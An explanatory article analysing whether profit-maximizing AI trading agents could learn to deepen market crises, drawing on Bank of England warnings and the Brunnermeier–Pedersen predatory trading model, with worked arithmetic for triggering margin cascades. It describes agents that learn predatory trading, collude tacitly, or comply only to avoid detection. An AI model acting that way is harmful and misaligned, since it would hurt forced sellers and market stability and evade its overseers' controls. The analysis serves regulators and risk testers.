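# Learned incentives to profit from instability in autonomous trading and other optimizing agents

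## Background: learning agents, price impact and forced selling

A learned incentive to profit from instability can arise when developers train software to maximize a measure such as trading profit in a system that the software's own actions can disturb. If an agent earns more when prices swing violently, or when other traders have to sell at any price, training may favour behaviour that makes such episodes more frequent or more severe, even though no programmer asked for it. Financial markets are the main case because profit is easy to measure there and orders move prices. The same reasoning applies to other optimizing software, such as a program that bids on behalf of a power plant and earns most during a shortage. "Instability" here means large price moves, or a loss of the ability to trade, out of proportion to any news about an asset's value.

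The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warned that trading models might learn that they profit from market stress, and might act to make it more likely. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported a related warning from Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee. Judging these warnings requires knowing how a trading agent learns and how one trader's sale can force another to sell.

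### How a trading agent learns

Take an agent that trades a single stock. At each step t it receives an observation s_t (recent prices, other traders' orders, its own cash and shares) and takes an action a_t, say selling 1,000 shares or doing nothing. It then receives a reward r_t, the number that its developer has chosen for it to maximize. For a trading agent this is usually the change in the value of its account, sometimes with a deduction for risk. The agent's policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action for each observation. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error so as to raise the expected total

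J(π) = E[r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …],

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

The agent's policy starts out close to random. In one trial, the agent happens to sell 1,000 shares, the price drops by 40 cents, and the agent buys the shares back for a gain of $400. The learning algorithm then raises the probability of selling in similar circumstances, whereas after a loss it would lower that probability. Over many trials, the policy shifts towards the actions that have made money.

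The update depends only on the size of the reward, so a $400 gain from predicting a price fall changes the policy in the same way as a $400 gain from a fall that the agent's own sale caused. With γ close to 1, the agent can also learn to take a loss now for a larger gain later. It cannot learn an effect that its training leaves out. If the developer replays recorded prices, the agent's orders do not change those prices, and a policy that works by moving the market earns nothing extra. The agent can learn such a policy in live trading or in a simulator where orders move prices.

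Another kind of learning agent, the LLM agent, is a large language model that someone has given instructions, tools and the authority to place orders. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes such agents as systems that apply a language model's reasoning to tasks like market prediction, portfolio choice and risk assessment. In many published designs, several agents divide the work, with analysts and researchers passing their views to a manager and a trader. An LLM agent's goal of making a profit comes from its instructions ("grow this account"), and a losing trade need not change the model. Its behaviour comes from the text and general tasks its maker trained it on, and that text includes a good deal of writing about people who made fortunes in crashes. A developer may also combine the two kinds of agent by training a language model further on trading results.

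### Order books and price impact

On most exchanges buyers and sellers meet in an order book, a list of standing offers. Suppose the best offer to sell a stock is $100.02, and the offers to buy are 500 shares at $99.98, 800 at $99.95 and 2,000 at $99.90. A trader who sells 1,500 shares at once fills the first two offers to buy and 200 shares of the third, for an average price of about $99.95. The best remaining offer to buy is now $99.90. The spread, which is the gap between the best buying and selling prices, has widened from 4 cents to 12.

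Liquidity is how much one can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much. This order book has modest liquidity, and much of it comes from market makers, firms that quote both a buying and a selling price and earn the spread between them. They can widen or withdraw their quotes within moments, so a market that looked liquid in calm conditions may be much less liquid when prices fall.

A trade's price impact is the change in price that it causes. Part of the impact is temporary, because new offers to buy arrive and the price climbs back towards $99.98. Another part is permanent, because other traders suspect that the seller knew something and lower their estimates of the stock's value. The simplest models make both parts proportional to the size of the order. In real markets, impact tends to grow more slowly, roughly with the square root of the order's size.

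A trader cannot make money just by moving a price. To bet on a fall, a trader can sell short by borrowing shares, selling them, and buying them back later to return to the lender. Suppose that in a thinly traded stock, every 1,000 shares sold permanently lowers the price by $1, and every 1,000 bought permanently raises it by $1. An agent that shorts 1,000 shares at $100 pushes the price down to $99 and receives an average of about $99.50 a share. Buying the shares back pushes the price up to $100 again and costs the same average of $99.50 a share. The agent breaks even before temporary impact, the spread and the lender's fee, which leave it with a loss. To profit, it needs other traders to respond to the fall by selling too, or a second position that pays when the price drops.

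### How one margin call leads to another

Some traders are forced to sell when prices fall, usually because they are using leverage (borrowing money to hold a larger position). A lender who finances shares requires the borrower's own capital to stay above some fraction of the position's value. When it drops below that level, the lender makes a margin call, and the borrower must add cash or sell.

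Fund A owns a million shares at $100. It has put in $20 million of its own and borrowed $80 million, and its lender requires capital of at least 15% of the position. Bad news lowers the price to $92. The shares are now worth $92 million, the debt is still $80 million, and the fund's capital has fallen to $12 million, or 13% of the position. The fund has no spare cash, but if the price stayed at $92, it could meet the requirement by selling about 130,000 shares, which would cut its position to $80 million.

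Selling lowers the price. If every 100,000 shares sold lowers it by $1 for as long as the selling lasts, the first sale takes the price to about $90.70. The fund loses more than $1 million, which leaves its capital at 13.7% of the smaller position and triggers another margin call. By the time it meets the requirement, it has sold about 286,000 shares, more than twice the original figure, and the price is near $89.14.

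Fund B holds the same stock but was more careful, putting in $23 million and borrowing $77 million. At $92, its capital was a comfortable 16% of the position's value, but at $89.14 it is 13.6%. Fund B gets a margin call of its own and initially has to sell about 92,000 shares. Those sales lower the price again and put fund A, which had only just satisfied its lender, back in breach.

| | Price | Fund A's capital, share of position | Fund B's capital, share of position |
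|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | $100.00 | 20% | 23% |
| After the news | $92.00 | 13.0% | 16.3% |
| After fund A has sold | $89.14 | 15.0% | 13.6% |

The news justified a fall of $8, and fund A's need for cash caused a further fall of $2.86. If nothing else has changed, the price should recover once the forced selling ends. Economists call this sort of temporary fall price overshooting. Neither fund did anything odd from its own point of view. The Bank of England says such episodes happen partly because individual institutions may not take account of their collective effect on the market.

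A trader who knows what price would trigger fund A's margin call can sell short before the price falls that far, let the fund's forced selling push it down further, and buy back below the average price at which the trader sold. Economists call this predatory trading. Traders can also do the reverse to short sellers, because a rising price can trigger margin calls that force short sellers to buy.

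### Positions that gain from turmoil

Short positions and put options both gain directly when a stock's price falls. A put option gives its holder the right to sell at a fixed price, so a put that cost $1 and allows a sale at $95 is worth $5.86 when the stock trades at $89.14. Options also tend to rise in price when traders expect larger swings in either direction, so a holder can profit from instability even if the stock's price ends where it began.

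Investors with cash can profit from the recovery. Someone who buys from fund A at $89.14 and sells at $92 earns 3.2%, perhaps within days. Market makers can also profit during a crisis because spreads widen. If the spread goes from 4 cents to 20, each completed pair of trades brings in five times as much, provided that customers keep trading and the price does not move sharply against the firm while it is holding stock.

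Most of these positions also benefit others. A pension fund that owns puts is insured against a fall in prices, so it may not need to sell in a panic. Short sellers bring down prices that optimistic buyers have pushed too high. The buyer with cash provides the money fund A lacks, and with more such buyers the price would never have fallen to $89.14. The wide spread pays market makers to stay when they would otherwise leave. So profiting from a crisis is poor evidence that a trader wanted it, let alone contributed to it. An agent has an incentive to destabilize the market only if it can make turmoil more likely or more severe, and if the extra profit exceeds the cost of doing so.

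### How much AI trades in late 2026

Trading firms have used statistical models for decades. According to the Bank of England's 2025 assessment, which drew on conversations with high-frequency firms and systematic hedge funds, these models have evolved from simple linear ones to decision trees and neural networks, mostly built in-house. No single technique generally outperforms the others, or even older strategies. The models typically predict prices, and further layers turn those forecasts into trades within risk limits. Firms that use neural networks mostly keep a human in the loop.

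This division of labour matters for incentives. A forecaster is trained to reduce the gap between predicted and actual prices. It is not rewarded for profit, so a crisis brings it no advantage, although a firm that keeps whichever models made money last year slowly selects for profit. Reinforcement learning also suits the task of splitting a large order into small pieces to limit its price impact. An agent trained for this task is rewarded for low trading costs, which gives it no incentive to favour a disorderly market.

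An agent that decides for itself what to buy, when and how much is closer to the kind the argument is about. Firms were experimenting with such agents in 2025, but the Bank of England found no sign that they were widely used. They need far more good data than many markets can supply, they may behave unexpectedly in conditions unlike those they were trained on, and their positions are hard for risk managers to interpret. The Bank added that a sufficiently autonomous model might not follow the rules against market abuse. In 2026, on the Atlanta Fed conference panel *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?*, the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky still described AI's presence in the market as relatively small.

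The latest regulatory figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), its fourth survey with the Financial Conduct Authority. Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026) reported that autonomous trading and execution remained limited. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of Financial Times coverage, about 80% of the firms had deployed AI agents of some kind, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within the next year. It also reported that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to make trading decisions on its own.

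About 100 UK firms completed the whole survey, all reporting on themselves, so it could easily miss a few aggressive trading houses. It also doesn't show a trend, because the 2% figure from the 2024 survey was the share of AI applications that firms described as fully autonomous, while the new 2% is a share of firms.

Retail trading is moving in the opposite direction. In May 2026 Robinhood, a US brokerage app, began letting customers connect AI agents to dedicated accounts, where, The Information reported, an agent can trade without a human approving each transaction. Customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July. By late September more than 150,000 customers had one, according to Robinhood (2026), which also announced agents built into the app. The built-in agents need approval for each trade by default, but the customer can switch this off. Crowdfund Insider's *A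 New Era of Trading* lists Webull, Public.com and eToro among the platforms with related services, and says older brokers such as Schwab do not offer them.

Robinhood's managers said on the earnings call transcribed in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026) that its agent accounts held just over $250 million in October. That is about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion on the platform and, using the September customer count, roughly $1,700 per customer. One agent with $1,700 cannot noticeably move the price of a large stock, but a great many might if they sold together. Wang and Saxena point out that builders tend to copy a few published designs that share the same models and news feeds.

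## The argument that a profit-maximizing agent could learn to deepen crises

Trading agents that share a design may all sell at once and deepen a fall from which none of them gains. An agent could also learn that it profits from a fall and help to cause the next one. Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the financial system as a whole, proposed this idea in a May 2024 speech at the University of Exeter, *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024). He called his analysis an extended thought experiment and built it around two imaginary traders, Val and Flo.

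### Val and Flo

Val and Flo are both what Hall calls deep trading agents, neural networks that choose and carry out trading strategies. Val, a value trader, estimates what an asset is worth from economic data, buys below that estimate and sells above it, which tends to pull prices towards fair value. Flo tries to predict which other traders will soon have to buy or sell, perhaps because of a risk limit or a month-end rebalancing, and trades ahead of them. If a bond is already cheap but a large fund must sell more of it, Val buys and Flo sells, and Flo's selling makes the bond cheaper still.

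Hall feared that Val would do well for years, attract most of the capital, and then meet a shock unlike anything in its training data. He compared this with Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that had Nobel laureates among its founders and almost collapsed in 1998. A sudden imbalance between buyers and sellers hurts Val, but Flo can profit from it. Hall asked why Flo would not then act to make such imbalances larger or more frequent. At the extreme, Flo would learn that instability offers the best profits and would amplify any outside shock, and this tendency might go unnoticed on a normal day.

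Hall told his audience that the risks came from the "potential future implementation" of such agents, not from anything he saw in the market. He cited a survey by the Dutch regulator in which trading firms relied mostly on linear and logistic regression. The views were his own, and the Reuters reporter David Milliken noted that Hall considered the concerns largely hypothetical for now. In October 2025, Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point, according to Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. In November 2026 he was still describing possible harms, saying that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, as Jakubowski reported.

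The Bank of England's warning about models that learn to profit from stress came from the Committee as a body in April 2025. The Committee gave it as one example of how more autonomous models might exploit weaknesses in other firms' trading strategies and so trigger or amplify price moves. It added that such behaviour could emerge without the human manager's intention or knowledge. It discussed correlated positions and fire sales separately, as another possible cause of similar damage.

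Neither Hall nor the Committee estimated how likely this is or listed all the conditions the agent and its market would have to meet.

### Five premises

For an agent to learn to deepen crises by maximizing profit, five things have to hold together:

1. The agent earns more in an unstable market than in a calm one.
2. Its actions can make instability likelier or deeper, at a cost below the gain.
3. Training or experience reveals this.
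4. Neither the agent's reward nor any constraint on its actions charges it for the harm.
5. Rivals' responses do not remove the opportunity.

If any of these premises is false, the argument fails for that agent in that market, though it may still hold for other agents or markets. Hall's speech is most useful on the profits available in turmoil, on learning and on regulation. It contains little about the cost of moving a market or how other traders would respond to an agent like Flo.

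### When a push pays

Premises 1 and 2 amount to a comparison of gain and cost. Suppose the agent can push on the market by an amount a, for instance by selling a shares that it would otherwise have kept. The push costs c(a) in spread, price impact and fees. Instability then follows with probability p(a). The agent's profit before the cost of the push is G if the market becomes unstable and g if it stays calm. Its expected profit is

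V(a) = p(a)G + (1 − p(a))g − c(a) = g + p(a)(G − g) − c(a).

Pushing a little harder raises expected profit as long as

p′(a)(G − g) > c′(a),

where p′(a) is the increase in the probability of instability from one more share sold, and c′(a) is the cost of selling it.

Suppose G − g is $10 million, and a push of a given size raises the probability of instability from 1% to 3%. The extra two percentage points are worth 0.02 × $10 million, or $200,000. A push that costs $150,000 is profitable, with an expected gain of $50,000, but one that costs $250,000 is not. Even with the profitable push, no instability follows 97 times in 100 and the agent loses the $150,000 it spent, so the trading record of an agent that profits from this strategy could look like a long run of small mistakes.

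Comparing the gain and cost of small steps can mislead when the market has a threshold. Fund A, the leveraged fund in the earlier example, would have received its margin call at a price of about $94.12. Selling enough to lower the price from $96 to $94.50 costs money and triggers nothing, while a slightly larger sale triggers the cascade. An agent that tries only small sales would conclude that pushing the price down loses money. The right comparison here is between the total gain, (p(a) − p(0))(G − g), and the total cost, c(a).

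A push may also make a crisis deeper, in which case G itself grows with a and the condition becomes

p′(a)(G(a) − g) + p(a)G′(a) > c′(a).

The added term depends on how likely a crisis already is. Suppose a push would not change that probability but would add $500,000 to the agent's profit in a crisis. On an ordinary day, when a crisis is 1% likely, the push is worth $5,000, probably less than it costs. After a shock has made a crisis 60% likely, the same push is worth $300,000. The incentive could therefore stay hidden until a shock hits, as Hall suggests, without the agent concealing anything, because on most days there may be nothing to gain.

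### What would count as evidence

The premise that the agent earns more in an unstable market is the easiest to check, because it depends mainly on what the agent holds. Puts, short positions, spare cash and a record of profits concentrated on turbulent days are all evidence for it. The premise is less likely to hold for an agent that borrows heavily and gets margin calls, or for a market maker that tends to be holding stock when prices drop.

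The agent's incentives also depend on whose profit the developer rewards. A bank's trading desk might make $10 million in a crisis in which the bank's loans lose $30 million. The bank loses $20 million overall, but an agent rewarded for the desk's profit does better in the crisis than in calm.

The argument assumes that the agent can cause or deepen instability cheaply. This is more plausible if the market is thin or if leveraged funds are known to be near their limits. A simulation would also support the assumption if crises became rarer or milder when the agent's orders were removed. Hall mentions that some high-frequency programs already submit small orders and watch the response, an inexpensive way to find where a market is weak. The assumption is less plausible if the market is deep enough for impact costs to cancel the gain, or if the agent has very little money.

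Market history is poor evidence of whether an agent's push caused a crisis, because nobody can rerun the day without the push. If a push raises the probability of a crisis from 1% to 3%, one in three of the crises that follow a push would have happened anyway.

**Discovery through training.** Neither Hall nor the Committee discusses a difficulty for this argument, which is that the agent would struggle to learn from trading that the push is profitable. The push in the earlier example costs $150,000 and produces an average net gain of $50,000. Because a crisis changes the day's profit by $10 million, a $50,000 advantage is very hard to distinguish from noise. To detect it with ordinary statistical confidence (a difference of two standard errors), the agent would need about 6,200 days with the push and as many without, or about fifty years of trading.

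An agent that learned only from its own live results would probably never discover that deepening a crisis can be profitable. A simulator, however, could run through fifty years of trading days in a short time, and Hall imagines Flo training in one alongside other learning agents. An agent could also learn from intermediate signs, such as a price nearing a fund's margin threshold, without waiting for a full crisis. An LLM agent might need no trials if its training text had already described the strategy.

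The most direct test would be to train two identical agents, one in a simulated market that reacts to its orders and one on replayed prices. If only the agent in the reactive market learned to sell into falling prices, that would strongly support the premise. If agents repeatedly failed to learn this in the reactive market under realistic costs, that would be evidence against the premise.

The Bank of England has some of the tools to test for this. Its Project Logos, run with the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub, puts AI agents in charge of portfolios in simulated markets, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). But the testing that Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden described to lawmakers in April was to focus on herding, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). A test designed to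 detect many agents selling together could easily miss one agent that profits from the others' sales.

Hall grants that human traders have the same incentive in principle, and says that the Financial Conduct Authority deals with it through its rules on market abuse. An expected penalty is part of the cost in the formula. A 10% chance of a $1 million fine adds $100,000, which raises the cost of the push from $150,000 to $250,000 and makes it unprofitable.

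A human trader considers the possible fine and the prospect of losing a career. A learning agent accounts for the fine only if it is part of the agent's reward. If the reward is daily trading profit, a fine that the firm pays three years later does not affect what the agent has learned. But the firm's managers have a reason to act because regulators hold them responsible, and they can impose limits that stop the agent before it pushes the market far enough to matter.

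The premise is therefore better supported for an agent rewarded on raw profit under loose limits than for one under tight limits. Restrictions seem to be common at UK firms. Business Quarter reports that in the October 2026 survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of respondents had agents that could act within defined restrictions, and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy. These figures cover all uses of agents, not just trading.

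A written limit also has to work in practice. Hall was cautiously optimistic that firms could train an agent to respect a regulator's rule book, but he wanted tests of whether the agent valued compliance itself or merely avoided getting caught. Recent incidents cited in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) give some reason for caution. They showed how hard it is to align and control AI agents, individually and in groups, although the report links them to cyber and operational risk, not to trading.

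The argument assumes that rivals will leave the opportunity in place. If other traders see that a fall comes from forced selling, they can buy, and the price will drop less. They may also learn to recognize when an agent is pushing the price down and trade against it, and funds that have suffered once may hold more cash. The assumption would look weak if the profits from instability shrank as rivals caught on, and strong if those profits lasted for years after the strategy became common knowledge.

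More competition might not help. Hall expects capital to flow to whichever strategy performs best, but that capital could arrive as cash waiting to buy bargains or as more agents like Flo. Several such agents selling ahead of the same fund would have to share the gain, but each would need to spend less to push the price down. They also may not compete very hard. Hall cites simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji in which trading agents learned to keep their profits nearly as high as a cartel's.

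### Behaviour that looks similar

Many kinds of behaviour amplify a crisis or profit from it without an incentive to destabilize. If an action would still be profitable even if it had no effect on how likely or how deep the crisis is, that incentive isn't needed to explain it.

Herding passes this test easily, because a trader who sells when a model predicts a fall would still sell even if the sale had no effect on the market. Breeden was describing herding when she raised concerns, quoted in FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*, about agents that respond alike to the same triggers. The Bank of England calls firms that overlook their collective effect "outcome agnostic", whereas Flo's profit depends on the outcome.

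When one company runs the same agent in 10,000 accounts, each too small to move the price, whether the agent can learn to profit from a crash depends on how the company adjusts it. If the company adjusts the agent according to what each account gains by deviating from the rest, the agent has no way to learn that selling together is profitable. If the company instead runs one version in every account for a month, another version the next month, and keeps whichever earned more, it is selecting on the joint effect of all 10,000 accounts. It could then keep a version that profits by crashing the price.

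Forced sellers also amplify a fall, but they lose money by it and so have no reason to welcome it. In the autumn of 2026, hedge funds that were cutting their borrowing helped push up French government bond yields, according to market intelligence in the Bank of England's November report. If fund A, which had to sell about 286,000 shares, sells 400,000 and plans to buy back the difference after fund B's margin call, the sale of the extra 114,000 is predatory trading. In the order book, it looks the same as the forced selling.

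Even a fund that holds puts as insurance can be hard to classify, because the dealer who sells the puts usually hedges by shorting the stock, and must short more as the price falls. A very large purchase of puts can therefore deepen a crash even though the buyer never sells a share. A fund that buys only enough puts to protect its holdings gains passively, but an agent that buys ten times as many because it has learned how dealers hedge is using the dealers to push the price down.

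Price manipulation overlaps with the incentive to destabilize, but each can occur without the other. For example, a trader might own an option that pays $1 million if a stock closes above $100. If the stock is at $99.98 a minute before the close, the trader could buy enough shares to push it above $100. This would be manipulation, but it would cause almost no instability.

A market maker might withdraw its quotes as prices begin to fall in order to avoid losses. It might also withdraw because its absence will widen the spread, allowing it to return and earn five times as much per trade. In that case, it has deepened the instability for profit without placing an order. This is not manipulation under the narrow definition, which covers only profits from price changes that a trader's own orders cause.

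Making crises unprofitable would not stop a saboteur, who wants to damage a country's markets and will spend $250,000, or even $25 million, to do it. A case between the saboteur and the ordinary investor is the customer who tells an LLM agent to "make the most of any turbulence", suspects how it might do so, and deliberately avoids checking. This customer would be just as happy to earn the money in a calm market, so malice seems the wrong word, but carelessness seems too weak.

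### Having the incentive, acting on it and intending harm

Whether an agent has an incentive to destabilize depends on its reward, its positions and its market. An analyst could in principle calculate the incentive from G, g, p and c before the agent trades. Whether the agent has learned to act on it depends on its policy, and the best evidence is a pattern in its trading. If it sells heavily when it owns puts and a leveraged fund is close to a margin call, but not when either condition is missing, the pattern would be hard to explain as forecasting or routine risk control. Hall proposes stress tests that look for tendencies to amplify shocks, since normal conditions would not reveal such tendencies.

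The arithmetic on noisy profits suggests that an agent can have the incentive for years without discovering it. An agent can also learn the habit without having the incentive, for example if a developer trains it in a simulator where pushing prices costs little and then deploys it in a deep market where doing so loses money. The agent would keep pushing prices until somebody retrained it or switched it off.

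Intending harm requires more than either of these, because the agent would have to represent the harm as a goal or as a means that it accepts. A small network that turns recent prices into orders may contain no such representation. An LLM agent is a harder case. Before trading, it might write that a certain fund must sell below $94 and that the agent should therefore sell first. This plan includes a forced sale, but its aim is profit and it may not mention harm. The written reasoning may also be a poor guide to what produced the order.

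Hall makes a similar point about collusion. He says agents like Flo would collude because it is profitable in repeated dealings, not because they are immoral. A supervisor who searched only for incriminating messages or instructions could therefore clear an agent even though the timing of its sales would have revealed what it was doing.

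## The theory of predatory trading

Whether predatory trading is profitable depends on how the forced seller, rival traders and ordinary investors respond. Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2005), in *Predatory Trading*, worked out the answer in a model where each large trader chooses its best strategy given what the others do.

### The market in the model

The market has one risky asset with a fixed supply of S shares. At a known future time T, each share pays an uncertain amount that averages µ. Until then, two kinds of investor hold the shares.

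Long-term investors, such as pension funds and individuals, want to hold (µ − p)/λ shares when the price is p. They will hold more only if the price falls. They look only at the current price and do not try to profit from swings, because they lack the information, skill or time to predict them. Large traders, such as hedge funds, hold X shares between them, which leaves S − X for the long-term investors. The price at which long-term investors will hold that many is

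p = µ − λ(S − X).

If λ is 1, each share the large traders sell lowers the price by 1, and each share they buy raises it by 1.

Because the price is below µ, every large trader would like to own as much of the asset as possible, but each has a position limit, x̄, which represents a risk limit or a shortage of capital. Even at their limits, the large traders together cannot hold the whole supply. If they could, they would bid the price up to µ and leave no profit. As a group, they can buy or sell up to A shares per unit of time. Trading faster incurs an extra cost high enough that none of them does it. When all I of them sell together, each can sell A/I shares per unit of time.

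At some point, one or more large traders become distressed and must sell everything, at a speed of at least A/I. The others learn who is in distress. At first, Brunnermeier and Pedersen take the distress as given, as if losses elsewhere had caused it.

### A worked example

The numerical example has two large traders, with S = 40, µ = 140, λ = 1 and A = 20. Each trader has a limit of 10 shares and starts with 8, so the price is 140 − (40 − 16) = 116 before one of them becomes distressed.

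The best response of the other trader, which the paper calls a predator, is to sell too. Both sell at a speed of 10, and after 0.8 units of time each has sold all 8 of its shares and the price is 100. The predator then buys 10 shares to reach its limit, which brings the price back to 110. The price would also have ended at 110 if the predator had never sold, so the price overshot by 10.

To see why selling pays, suppose the predator sells k shares alongside the victim and then stops. Each share it sells comes with one of the victim's, so the price falls by 2 each time, from 116 to 116 − 2k, and the predator receives 116 − k on average. The victim then sells its remaining 8 − k shares alone, which takes the price to 108 − k. The predator buys back its k shares as the price climbs to 108, at an average of 108 − k/2. The 2 extra shares that take it to its limit cost the same whether or not it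 sold first. Its gain compared with waiting is therefore

k(116 − k) − k(108 − k/2) = 8k − k²/2.

The predator's profit rises until k = 8, where it equals 32. The eighth share still earns 0.50, because the predator sells it at 101 on average and buys it back at 100.50. The predator therefore keeps selling below 110, even though it knows the price will return there.

The victim loses the same 32. It sells its shares at an average of 108 and receives 864, whereas without the predator's selling it would have sold them at an average of 112 and received 896. The table also includes a third possibility, in which the survivor helps by buying its 2 extra shares while the victim is still selling.

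| | Survivor buys at once | Survivor waits | Survivor sells 8 shares first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's proceeds from 8 shares | 910 | 896 | 864 |
| Survivor's net cost of ending with 10 shares | 232 | 218 | 186 |
| Long-term investors' net payment for 6 more shares | 678 | 678 | 678 |

The long-term investors pay the same in every column because they buy and sell along the same demand curve, so the survivor's entire saving comes from the victim.

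A risk manager who measured liquidity on a calm day would expect the sale to cost 32, because the shares are worth 928 at the market price and the victim would receive 896 by selling alone. With a predator, the sale costs 64. If the victim hesitates, perhaps hoping for good news, and the predator finishes selling before the victim starts, the victim receives only 832, which raises the cost to 96, and the predator's gain doubles to 64. A trader therefore has more to gain if it is fast enough to sell first.

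### Why this is not price manipulation

The predator's own price impact contributes nothing to its profit, because buying back its 8 shares raises the price by as much as selling them lowered it. Brunnermeier and Pedersen show that this holds for any trading plan in their model. Once a trader's starting and final positions are fixed, the only part of its trading cost that it can still change is

λ ∫ a(t) X₋(t) dt,

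where a(t) is the speed at which the trader buys (negative when it sells) and X₋(t) is what all the other large traders hold at that moment. To keep this low, a trader should sell while the others still hold a lot and buy once they hold little. In the example, the predator sells 8 shares while the victim's holding falls from 8 to 0, an average of 4, and buys when the victim holds nothing. Its gain is 8 × 4 = 32, as before.

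Predatory trading profits from the price changes that the victim's orders cause, so it is not manipulation in the narrow sense. Without a victim, the round trip would earn nothing. In a simulated market with this kind of price impact but no leveraged funds, a learning agent would find that pushing the price is never profitable, but it might still learn to push the price in a market that had such funds. A test for predatory behaviour therefore needs forced sellers as well as prices that respond to the agent's orders.

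### Competition, collusion and idle capital

With two or more predators, each wants to buy back before the others' purchases raise the price. They stop selling and start buying before the distressed traders have finished selling, so the price falls less than it would with a single predator. The overshoot is λx̄I_d/(I − 1), where I_d is the number of distressed traders.

Brunnermeier and Pedersen compare markets with 3, 9 and 27 large traders. In each market, a third of these traders are in distress, and all of them together start with 16 shares and have position limits that add up to 20. The price starts at 116 and ends at 113.33. The losses in the table, calculated from their formulas, are how much less the distressed traders receive than they would have by selling secretly.

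| Predators | Lowest price | Overshoot | Victims' combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, competing | 110.00 | 3.33 | 6.22 |
| 6, competing | 112.50 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 18, competing | 113.08 | 0.26 | none (a gain of 0.62) |
| 2, colluding | 100.00 | 13.33 | 28.44 |

If the two predators agree not to buy until the victim has finished, they act like a single predator, and the victim's loss is more than four times as large as it is without the agreement. Tacit collusion cannot arise in the model, because the traders do not see each other's trades. Brunnermeier and Pedersen note that it might arise if they did, since predators could then punish one that bought early. A later section covers some experiments with learning agents that bear on whether software would learn to collude in this way.

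Competition sometimes protects the victims less than it does in the third row. The traders in this example start at 80% of their limits. If they had started above about 82%, the victims would have lost money compared with a secret sale, no matter how many predators there were. The price would have dropped almost immediately to its new level, and the victims would have sold most of their shares at that price. A price chart with no rebound is therefore weak evidence that nobody preyed on the seller.

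**Idle capital.** Plenty of unused capital can prevent predation altogether. Suppose three traders can each hold at most 10 shares, and one of them is in distress. If each holds 8 shares, then from one survivor's position the other two traders hold 16 between them. They will end with 10, because the victim will sell everything and the other survivor will buy up to its limit. Since their combined holding will fall, the survivor profits by selling first. If each trader holds only 4 shares, the other two's combined holding will rise from 8 to 10, so the survivor profits by buying first. Both survivors buy at once, and the price never falls. The dividing line in this example is 5 shares each, half the limit. Idle capital has this effect only if there are at least two survivors. A lone predator still sells first, however much cash it has, because nobody will buy ahead of it.

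Traders are unlikely to leave that much capital idle. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, they choose their holdings knowing that one of them, picked at random, may get into distress. With three traders and a 10% chance of distress, each fills about 97% of its limit, or 95% if a distressed trader's position becomes public, which makes the position more costly to sell. Both figures are far above half. Idle capital earns nothing in normal times, so a trader will hold it only if it expects to buy cheaply in a crisis. If there were enough idle capital to prevent every crisis, nobody would earn anything by holding it.

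In the model, rivals can reduce the predator's profit almost to nothing, but they don't prevent predation. This result is relevant to the premise that rivals will leave the opportunity in place.

### Causing the distress

So far the predator has only exploited a sale that would have happened anyway. Brunnermeier and Pedersen then let distress depend on the price. A trader's wealth is the market value of its shares plus its other assets, minus its debts, and it must sell everything once its wealth falls to a threshold. A predator may now be able to cause the sale by driving the price down.

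In a variation on the two-trader example, the second trader holds 8 shares, owes 850 and must sell if its wealth falls to 30. At a price of 116, its wealth is 78. For simplicity, suppose the first trader wants to end with as many shares as it started with. If it sells 5, the price falls to 111 and the second trader's wealth to 38, which doesn't force a sale. The first trader then buys its shares back and breaks even. If it sells 6, the price falls to 110 and the second trader's wealth to 30, and the resulting forced sale lowers the price to 102. The first trader sold at an average of 113 and buys back at an average of 105, for a gain of 48.

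In the model, a failed attempt costs the predator nothing, and this assumption favors the predator more than any other. In a real market, a failed push loses money, and a predator that knows the victim's debts and threshold precisely will fail less often.

The victim loses much more than the predator gains. The victim's 8 shares would have paid 1,120 on average if held until time T, but the forced sale raises 848. The predator gets 48 of the 272 lost, and the other 224 goes to the long-term investors who take over the shares, as their reward for bearing more risk. An agent rewarded only for profit would treat this as an opportunity worth 48.

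Predatory trading is also harder to distinguish from manipulation when the predator causes the distress. The predator still profits from the victim's price impact, but the victim sells only because the predator's own orders lowered the price first.

One trader's failure makes it harder for the others to survive. Brunnermeier and Pedersen define a "survival hurdle", the wealth a trader needs to avoid distress when the market expects a given number of traders to fail. The hurdle rises with that number, because more forced sales push the price lower and fewer predators are left to compete for more victims.

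They illustrate this with six traders, A to F. A would fail if the market expected two failures including its own, B if it expected three, and C if it expected four. D, E and F start out safe. No trader is weak enough to fail first, so none fails. Then D suffers a large loss elsewhere and must sell. If everyone expects only D to fail, the predators sell briefly and only D fails. If everyone expects A, B, C and D to fail, the predators sell more heavily and all four fail. The model does not determine which of these happens. If E also suffers a large enough loss, two failures are certain, so A fails, then B, then C, and only F survives.

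A crisis can therefore begin with a panic among the weak traders or with coordinated selling by the strong ones. E and F might be able to ruin A together when neither could alone, but they would normally need an understanding between them to do it.

Distress can also spread to other markets, because a failing trader has to sell everything it owns and predators can sell the same assets, including those unrelated to its original loss. The trader may struggle to borrow its way out, because a lender that sees its positions learns what it will have to sell and could trade against it. A broker that finances the position may even have some freedom to mark down an illiquid asset and so trigger the forced sale. Brunnermeier and Pedersen argue that a central bank could stop the spread by rescuing one or two traders, which would also take away the predators' profit.

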